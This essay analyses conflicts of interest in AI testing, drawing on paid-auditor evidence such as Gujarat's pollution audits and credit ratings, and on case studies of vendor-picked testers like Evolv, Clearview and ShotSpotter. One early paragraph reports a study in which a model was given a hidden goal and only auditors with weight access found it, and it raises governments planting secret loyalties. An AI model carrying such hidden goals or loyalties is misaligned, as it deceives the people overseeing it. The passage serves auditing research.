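The government's wish to use the product can also affect its safety decisions. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. It cited national security, but also doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well as its existing users. The first is a regulator's concern and the second a customer's, and outsiders can't tell which counted for more.

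There is no public evidence that any administration has planted a secret loyalty in a model, so this part of the argument rests on motive and opportunity. Detection would also be difficult. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask the model questions failed. This result weakens their suggestion that independent researchers start auditing commercial models while Congress decides what to do, because most of those researchers can only ask the models questions. Their main proposal, a technical team that answers to Congress and has a legal right to test the models that government uses, is better.

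### What only a state can do

Some tests need government testers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, argues for state testers partly because some tests require secret information. A test of whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen, for example, may draw on classified data about existing pathogens. Some private staff can get security clearance, but companies have difficulty running large projects with classified material and cannot access the most sensitive material.

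A government can also get more from developers. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are several times as long as the week or less that outside testers had with some Claude models. If a government finds something dangerous, it may also be able to stop the release, which METR can't do.

These advantages apply to a fairly narrow set of tests. Thurnherr and colleagues themselves warn against overestimating the need for clearances, since much biological testing can use harmless questions, such as how well a model solves problems with ordinary laboratory methods. Checking a system's advice on housing support doesn't require classified data either. State leverage is also a mixed benefit, because the power that gets a tester into a developer's laboratory also gives the developer a reason to please the politicians who oversee the tester.

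### Who should build which tests?

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop a test. A government institute can build it alone or with hired experts, an outside group can build it with a grant, or the AI company can build it. They say the choice should depend on, among other things, what expertise the test needs, how secret the information is, how urgent the risk is, how much access to the model the builder must have, and whether the builder really wants to prevent the harm. The government's role should be larger when private builders have stronger conflicts of interest.

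That last rule works well when the developer has the conflict of interest, but it gives the wrong answer when the government does. The table applies their criteria to several kinds of test and adds the two in which a government has the most reason to favour itself.

| What the test measures | Who should build it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons, using secret data | A government institute | Buyers may never see the results |
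| Hacking ability | A government institute with hired experts | The experts may also work for developers |
| Help with ordinary laboratory work | Outside groups with public grants | The funder may struggle to judge quality |
| Faults that show only in a model's internal workings | The developer, with outsiders able to repeat the test | The developer still chooses where to look |
| Bias towards the government of the day | A body that answers to the legislature | Legislators have interests too |
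| Accuracy of benefits advice | The agency, with reviewers from outside the project | The agency wants to launch |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would also separate the people who set a standard from those who judge by it. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director does both under the executive order. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers' fees. They would be a good check on the NSA's technical mistakes, but a poor one on the government's own interests, because the Pentagon and other agencies fund them.

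*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which is part of the executive branch. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

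The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, which makes the companies their auditors' clients.

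## What happens when the company being tested pays the tester?

Companies in several older industries also pay the people who inspect them. Researchers who measured the effect found that reports were more lenient when the inspected company paid or could easily switch inspectors. There are no comparable measurements for AI testers, so a buyer has to judge how much of this evidence applies to them.

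### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most direct test was a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports.

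Regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took the 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly put 233 of them under a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

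- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never competed for the audits they were checking. Duflo and colleagues call the visits "backchecks".
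- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

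#### What changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The back-checks found that only 41% did. About 73% of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

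The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. More honest firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

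Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

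The fall in pollution is less certain than the change in the reports, because part of the fall comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300.

#### Why the parts can't be separated

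The researchers applied all four parts to the same plants, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. To test each part separately, they would have had to split the plants into several smaller groups, and 473 plants were too few for that.

Two findings give limited evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plant still chose and paid them, which tentatively suggests that checking helps even without the other parts.

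The parts also depend on one another. An auditor can collect the higher fee and still skip the measurements if no one checks its work. If plants still choose their own auditors, one that passes every check may find that no plant wants to hire it again. An assigned auditor can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover it. A reform of AI testing that copied only the central pool might not achieve the same 80% improvement.

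#### How well it carries over to AI

Gujarat's plants had to submit audits or risk losing their water and electricity, whereas frontier developers usually decide for themselves whether to invite a tester. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can test a frontier model before release.

Pollution is also easier to check with a second measurement. A college could sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. An evaluator can repeat a benchmark in the same way if the model hasn't changed, but a search for dangerous behaviour has no single correct result, and a second team may find a flaw that the first honestly missed. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore work much better for the benefits chatbot's score on 1,000 questions than for a search for deception.

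Auditors in Gujarat made up readings, while the evidence so far suggests that AI testers leave things out and soften their wording. AI buyers should expect a smaller improvement than Gujarat's because there is probably less outright fraud to remove.

### Bond ratings

A bond rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this difference to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

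Until 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, and Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The higher rating saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

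But higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the same switch, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. It suggests this happened because a contract between issuer and agency improves the flow of private information.

Both findings could apply to AI testing. A developer may show a tester it has hired unreleased models and internal records that it would never show an outsider. The buyer then gets a report that is better informed but favours the developer. This trade-off may have been worthwhile for ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s.

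Having issuers pay the agencies that rated them worked terribly for mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts how S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government for inflating those ratings. Frontier models are more like those securities than like ordinary bonds. They are new and complicated, and a buyer may replace one before anyone learns whether its test results were too generous.

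### Car exhaust tests and factory audits

Many US states require drivers to have their cars' exhaust tested. In 27 states, several licensed private firms do the testing, according to Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*. A driver who expects a problem can look for a lenient station.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. These are correlations, but they make sense together, since a station has more to lose by failing a car when the driver can go elsewhere. Inspectors can easily please a customer. Pierce and Snyder mention repeating the test until a borderline car seems to pass, testing a cleaner car in its place and diverting exhaust away from the equipment.

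According to the study, competition is especially likely to corrupt inspections when rules limit competition on price, presumably because leniency is then one of the few ways a station can attract customers. A large market in AI testing could have the same problem. If developers can choose among ten testers instead of two, the testers may become more lenient, and a fixed fee could make this worse.

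Clothing and toy brands use auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does, which allows a closer comparison. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

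Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factories and adjusted for how many earlier audits each had had. Nobody assigned the payer at random, but the brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the choice on a factory's record. The larger weakness is that nobody repeated the audits, so the study covers only the violations that auditors reported, not the ones they missed.

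The finding about returning auditors matters for AI because the same few groups test one model after another from the same developers. A returning tester may look for the problems it found last time and miss a new one. But the more experienced factory auditors found more violations, so requiring AI testers to switch developers would also lose some useful knowledge.

*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a Harvard Business School summary of research, reports that private inspectors tend to be more lenient when they can sell other services to the company they inspect. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, according to Tech Policy Press. Scale AI sells training data to the developers whose models it tests, which creates a similar temptation to be lenient.

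### Bias that testers don't notice

A tester can be biased without being dishonest. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second group.

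The auditors had nothing to gain from either answer. They had unusually good reasons to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal, and they were told on the consent form that the study was about bias.

In another experiment, volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each adviser then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million.

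Advisers on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on the sale price or on winning future work. The experiment had only 56 advisers, so it could have missed a modest difference. Even so, the result suggests that a flat fee, or a promise like OpenAI's that pay won't depend on the findings, doesn't remove the bias that comes from working for someone. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of gradual, often unconscious compromise "moral seduction".

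These volunteers had to act as advocates before they gave their private estimates, and AI testers don't, so the eight-percentage-point difference among the auditors is probably a better guide for AI. A bias of that size won't hide a disaster, but it could affect whether a tester describes a model's odd behaviour as deception or as a harmless mistake. The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging, because the same firms reported very differently once the plants were no longer their clients.

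### Reputation, lawsuits and inspections

Defenders of paid auditing argue that an auditor known for leniency loses its value to clients because nobody believes its reports. There is some truth in this. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also think reputation works better in markets with only a few large firms.

But a few large firms dominated credit ratings too, and their reputations didn't prevent the inflated ratings before 2008. Moody's employees later testified that the company encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share after it went public. An inaccurate report can also hurt a tester's reputation only if readers find out about the error. The developer knows which testers have been difficult, but the welfare agency may not even know who tested the model inside its chatbot.

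Lawsuits have a similar weakness. Moore and colleagues argue that legal penalties are distant and uncertain, while an auditor knows the client and can see how an unfavorable report would hurt it. Auditors can't correct a bias they haven't noticed. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* records a proposal to make AI auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". That could deter invented results and give a misled buyer someone to sue, but it would do little about a report worded slightly too favorably.

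The evidence for inspection is better. Besides their own back-checks, Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher pay reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. For years, Gujarat had threatened to decertify dishonest auditors, but the threat had little effect while the regulator rarely checked their work.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a permanent non-profit board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect auditors in the United States. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Auditors therefore risk punishment for being too lenient, as well as losing clients for being too strict. The board's effect is hard to isolate because the same law also increased criminal penalties and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Companies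 still choose and pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues don't consider the law a fundamental change in auditors' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke testers' accreditation. If this body also regularly repeated a sample of the testers' work, it would provide the checking that Gujarat's old system lacked.

### Who should choose and pay AI testers?

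Brundage and colleagues list several possible funding sources, including insurers, buyers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy. They don't recommend any one of them, because there is little evidence on how well each works. Other groups have made more definite proposals.

#### A clearinghouse that assigns testers

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

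This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat reform, and probably the best. A developer could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or punish a strict one by hiring somebody else next time. The main weakness is that joining is optional. A developer that disliked its results could leave and stop paying fees, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep developers happy even if individual auditors did not.

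Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence. To address this, they would have government oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself. But officials could pressure a federal clearinghouse just as they can pressure an agency.

#### A pooled fund

Under a plan published in Tech Policy Press, each frontier developer would contribute to a fund for testing. Its contribution would be about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the testers.

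The plan would end direct payment from developer to tester, but it suggests that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should get the fund started and that the industry should help decide who qualifies as a tester. Although developers compete, none wants a tester that regularly delays releases. Together they could keep the strictest testers off the list or stop contributing to the fund.

#### Insurers and buyers

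An insurer that has to pay when a system fails wants to know the real risk, so it has little reason to prefer a flattering test. But it cares only about the losses it covers. If a chatbot wrongly tells people they can't claim a benefit, most of them will never sue, and the insurer will pay nothing for their losses. The largest risks are also difficult to insure. Tech Policy Press points out that AI failures could be global, unlike car accidents, and that the law would have to make clear who was liable. Governments could help by requiring their frontier AI suppliers to have explicit cover for AI risks, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

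The factory study gives some support for having the buyer pay, since auditors reported more violations when the brand paid. But a buyer may also want a particular result. A welfare agency with a launch date to meet, for example, may want an AI system to pass. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards the position of the investor who pays for them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

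Cost is another problem. If fifty agencies use the same model, each may wait for another to pay for the test. A central purchasing body could pay once and share the result. Large customers can also demand an outside audit, and The Decoder reports that such demands, along with pressure from insurers, could lead developers to accept audits even without a law.

#### Limits on clients and job moves

Limiting how much revenue a tester can earn from one client would stop a single developer from threatening the tester's survival. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that supports this idea. The agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

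A limit on the share of a tester's income that can come from one client is hard to apply when there are so few frontier developers. If five developers pay a tester equally, it gets 20% of its income from each, so it would break a 15% limit unless it found other work. A limit also doesn't help if all the clients want leniency. An auditor of industrial plants in Gujarat could survive losing one plant, but its reputation for leniency helped it win others.

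Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between a developer and a testing organisation, in either direction. This makes testers less likely to go easy on a company in the hope of being hired soon. It doesn't remove conflicts of interest from shares they still hold or from friendships. It also temporarily excludes some of the people who know most about frontier models. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits.

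#### A market of licensed verifiers

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a different approach, in which government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Developers would opt in to get a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Licensing should keep out incompetent testers, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified. If developers can choose their verifier, this market would have the same fault as the exhaust-testing stations, with a much larger reward for passing.

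| Reform | Incentive it removes or weakens | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse that assigns testers | To please a developer in order to get the next job | The clearinghouse needs developers to stay |
| Pooled fund | To please the company that pays the bill | Developers may influence who qualifies |
| Payment by insurers | To flatter the developer | To ignore harm that nobody will claim for |
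| Payment by buyers | To flatter the seller | To approve a system that the buyer wants to launch |
| Limit on revenue from one client | To keep one vital customer | To be known as lenient among all customers |
| Cooling-off periods | To impress a future employer or protect a recent one | Shares and friendships |
| Licensed verifiers in competition | To save money by using unqualified staff | To win customers by being lenient |

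### The need for future access

None of these changes alone would give testers the right to examine a developer's next model, so they would still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Even a clearinghouse that assigned testers could not remove that reason if developers could turn them away. Plants in Gujarat could not legally avoid an audit by refusing a strict auditor. AI developers would need a similar duty to admit whichever tester they were assigned, either in law or in a contract with a customer large enough to insist on it.

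The welfare agency can't impose that duty on a frontier developer, but it can when buying its own chatbot. It could require every bidder to include a fixed testing charge in its price, choose the tester at random from a list of qualified firms, and have someone else repeat part of the work. Gujarat now does something similar. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, the regulator has used software since 2015 to assign auditors at random. The plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed cost, but they no longer choose the auditors.

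## Which independence assumptions have failed most often?

In documented cases of technology sold to public bodies, the most common failure is that the vendor picked the tester, paid it, or both. This happened in four of the five tests with enough evidence to judge. It does limited harm by itself, but buyers suffer more when the vendor also writes the test, when bad results stay private, or when the test covers something other than the product on sale.

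Nobody appears to have counted such failures systematically. A proper count would need a random sample of government purchases, the contracts behind the tests, and a repeat of each test, like the back-checks in Gujarat. The only evidence is a handful of exposed cases. The five tests discussed here were of products that public bodies bought. In each, a vendor or an official programme presented the tester as independent, and an official document or an established news outlet covers the main facts. None of the products is a language model, and one isn't AI. A sixth case, involving the start-up Delve, isn't counted because it rests on disputed accusations.

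### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from phones and keys, so that visitors don't have to empty their bags. Its chief executive said in 2021 that the scanners recognised "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, said the scanners were in more than 800 schools.

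In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a report on a trial of Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Ohio. The scanner's overall score was 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised this as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". A school district could reasonably have believed that a university had designed the test and published what it found.

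IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the trial. Its report, *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, describes how NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the scoring criteria, and Evolv filled it in and delivered the final version the day before the test. By IPVM's account, the criteria gave far more weight to features such as working lights than to finding weapons. A draft contract named Evolv as the sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs estimated the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, at a listed price of $10,000 each.

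NCS4 produced a 25-page public report and a 52-page private one, according to NBC Chicago. In the private report, large knives scored 1.3 out of 3, and Evolv's scanner missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. It also missed some very small handguns. The evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers". An Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete the knife score and the finding that "knives were not consistently detected", and neither appeared in the public report.

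NCS4 told the BBC that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. It also told IPVM that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", which is what Evolv had called this one. Evolv didn't dispute the private findings, and it let customers read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. It argued that publishing the findings would show attackers how to get past the scanners. That risk is a good reason to withhold which knives get through, but not to keep schools from learning that many do.

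In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a school's scanner had reportedly missed. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024. The complaint alleged that Evolv had hidden its part in designing the test and had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings (Ferguson, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). The settlement forbids Evolv to misrepresent tests and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. Evolv paid no money, disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024).

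Evolv had a similar problem in Britain, where it announced that a government security body had found its scanners highly effective. Silicon UK reports that the body doesn't do this kind of testing. Evolv then said that an independent company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the system using the body's standards. Metrix confirmed it had run tests but said it hadn't validated anything, because judging the results was outside its remit.

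### Clearview AI's two tests

Clearview AI sells face search to police forces. An officer uploads a photo, and the software looks for the same face among billions of pictures that Clearview has copied from the web. *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019) rated the software "100% accurate" across all racial and demographic groups.

The three were a former chief judge of New York State, an AI researcher and an urban analyst. Haskins and Mac, reporters at BuzzFeed News, found no sign that any of them had expertise in face recognition. A Clearview co-founder who had known the judge for years introduced him to the company, and the AI researcher met its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, through a mutual friend. The judge and the researcher both said they had worked unpaid.

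The panel used photos of 834 federal and state legislators to search Clearview's 2.8 billion pictures, and checked the top two matches for each legislator. Every match was correct. The panel said it had used the same basic method as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which tested Amazon's software in 2018 and found 28 false matches.

The two tests measured different things. The ACLU searched for members of Congress among 25,000 arrest photos to see how often the software wrongly matched them to someone else. Clearview's panel searched for well-known people in a database that almost certainly contained them, so its test couldn't show how often the software would match an innocent person when the real suspect was missing from the database. Ton-That replied that Clearview's database was more than 100,000 times larger, which made the test harder. A larger database does contain more lookalikes,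 but it is also more likely to include the right person.

Haskins and Mac found the panel's report in a sales pitch to the North Miami police that they obtained through a public records request. When the ACLU complained, Clearview took the organisation's name off its website but continued to advertise the panel's approval. Its lawyer, Ekeland, also enclosed the report in a letter to a US senator.

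In 2021 Clearview entered a test run by NIST, the US standards institute. Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* (2021) reports that its algorithm ranked in the top ten of more than 300, and that police had already been using it for over two years. NIST was a far better tester than the panel, but this test checked whether two photos showed the same person, as a passport gate does. University of Notre Dame's *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test* points out that police use Clearview to pick one face out of billions. Clearview also did well in NIST's test of one-to-many searches later that year, but a police force that bought the software between the two tests had no NIST result yet for the kind of search it needed.

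### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor sensors that listens for gunfire. Staff at its maker, SoundThinking, review each suspicious sound and alert the police if they think it was a shot. SoundThinking claims the system is 97% accurate and reports gunfire that never happened 0.5% of the time. A spokesperson told ASIS International that an outside firm had "independently verified" the accuracy figure.

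Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) discloses that SoundThinking commissioned the firm. Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when ShotSpotter sent 270,367 alerts, using SoundThinking's records. Those records list an error only if a police client reports one and SoundThinking agrees, so an alert counts as correct if officers arrive at an empty street and don't report an error.

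Edgeworth tested for this risk by removing the clients that reported the fewest errors, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this test compares clients only with one another. If nearly all of them ignore most false alarms, the accuracy figure will look stable but still be much too high.

The best evidence on this comes from police records. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined eight months of alerts and found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% as shootings. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and found no evidence either way for the other 771.

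The police department objected that many unconfirmed alerts may have been real shots, since a shooter can leave no trace, so the 13% confirmed in June isn't an accuracy rate. But the 47 unfounded alerts alone were 5% of alerts, ten times SoundThinking's claimed false alarm rate. One month in one city can't disprove a national average, but the size of the gap suggests that many false alarms never enter the company's records.

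The police department's own contract had the same blind spot. It required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms raise this score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed or wrongly dismissed 30 shootings, so it scored 78% (105 ÷ 135). If it had also sent 165 false alarms, it would have reached the 90% target (270 ÷ 300).

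SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) answers the charge that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable with "Not true". Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that the company has never allowed a reasonable level of independent review or repetition. Edgeworth had also published a report attacking a critical study of ShotSpotter. According to Edgeworth Analytics, SoundThinking (then itself called ShotSpotter) commissioned that report too. An auditor that also defends its client in public faces what accountants call an advocacy threat.

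### Microsoft's government cloud

FedRAMP, a programme within GSA, reviews cloud services so that agencies don't each have to repeat the work. The cloud company hires and pays outside assessors to do part of the review. In 2026 the news organisation ProPublica described how this worked for GCC High, a Microsoft suite of office software for sensitive government data. The suite isn't an AI product, but FedRAMP also oversees cloud services through which agencies get AI.

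Microsoft hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment, but that both recommended the product. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts confidentially because it knew they might leave them out of reports their clients would read. Agencies that relied on the official reports didn't get these warnings.

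The Justice Department adopted Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, and other agencies took that as a sign that it met federal standards. FedRAMP staff were still asking Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data, and they still didn't have the diagrams after three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions. A new team examined two of the suite's many services in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product that December, largely because so many agencies already used it, and attached a warning about unknown risks.

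Kratos said it "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire didn't answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft said it had supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. GSA denied that the payment system creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. The claim about the assessors' private doubts comes from one unnamed person, but it is more believable because FedRAMP itself failed to get the diagrams.

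The Justice Department took Microsoft's side in the dispute. The department's chief information officer had approved GCC High and would have had to answer for a serious hack, and the department could not easily switch to another product. None of the seven assumptions covers a buyer's wish to believe a good result. New York's police department, which had spent more than $45 million on ShotSpotter, may have had a similar reason to defend it.

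### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies pass security and privacy audits. In 2026 *Delve*, an anonymous series by DeepDelver, who claims to be a former client, accused the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The audit firms allegedly signed without checking. If this is true, customers of Delve's clients trusted audits that were never properly done. Inc. notes that those customers may include governments.

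Delve's founders deny the fraud accusations. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes them blaming "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Delve said its reports were similar because they used standard templates. But one founder admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short", and Delve dropped some audit firms and offered free new audits, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university. Neither The Tech nor Inc. mentions an official finding against the company.

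### Counting the failures

The table scores each test against the seven assumptions. A dash means that the assumption didn't come into play.

| Assumption | Evolv, stadium trial | Clearview, panel | Clearview, first NIST test | ShotSpotter, audit | GCC High, assessments | Delve, if the accusations are true | Failures in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company neither picks nor pays the tester | Failed | Failed | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | 4 |
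| 2. The tester decides what to test and how | Failed | Unclear | Partly failed | Partly failed | Held | Failed | 1, plus 2 partly |
| 3. The tester has enough access and time | Held | Unclear | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | 2 |
| 4. The tester may publish bad news | Failed | Unclear | Held | Unclear | Failed | Unclear | 2 |
| 5. The tested system is the one on sale | Partly failed | Held | Failed | Held | Unclear | Unclear | 1, plus 1 partly |
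| 6. The developer hasn't seen the test material | Failed | Failed | Held | – | – | – | 2 |
| 7. Testers who agree don't share data, tools or blind spots | – | – | – | Failed | Unclear | – | 1 |

Some of these scores are debatable. NIST wrote its own tests, but Clearview chose which one to enter. SoundThinking decided what Edgeworth would audit, though Edgeworth added checks of its own. Evolv's trial used one sensitivity setting, and a school may use another. Clearview knew the panel's test material in advance because the panel copied a published test and used public photos. ShotSpotter fails on the seventh assumption because SoundThinking's and Edgeworth's figures agree only when they are based on the same records. The third and fourth failures for GCC High depend on the account that Kratos disputes.

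If a partial failure counts as half, the ranking by frequency is:

1. Who picks and pays the tester (4)
2. Control of the test, access and time, freedom to publish, and unseen test material (2 each)
3. Whether the tested system is the one on sale (1.5)
4. Shared data or blind spots (1)

Only the top place in the ranking means much, because changing a single score would reorder the rest. In all four tests where the vendor chose or paid the tester, at least one other assumption also failed, and in Evolv's test three others did. In the first NIST test, only one assumption failed fully.

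### Why exposed cases mislead

The true rate is almost certainly lower than four out of five. Payment by the vendor is one of the easiest failures to expose, because it leaves contracts and invoices that journalists look for. These tests also became well known partly because critics had objected to how the vendor chose or paid the tester.

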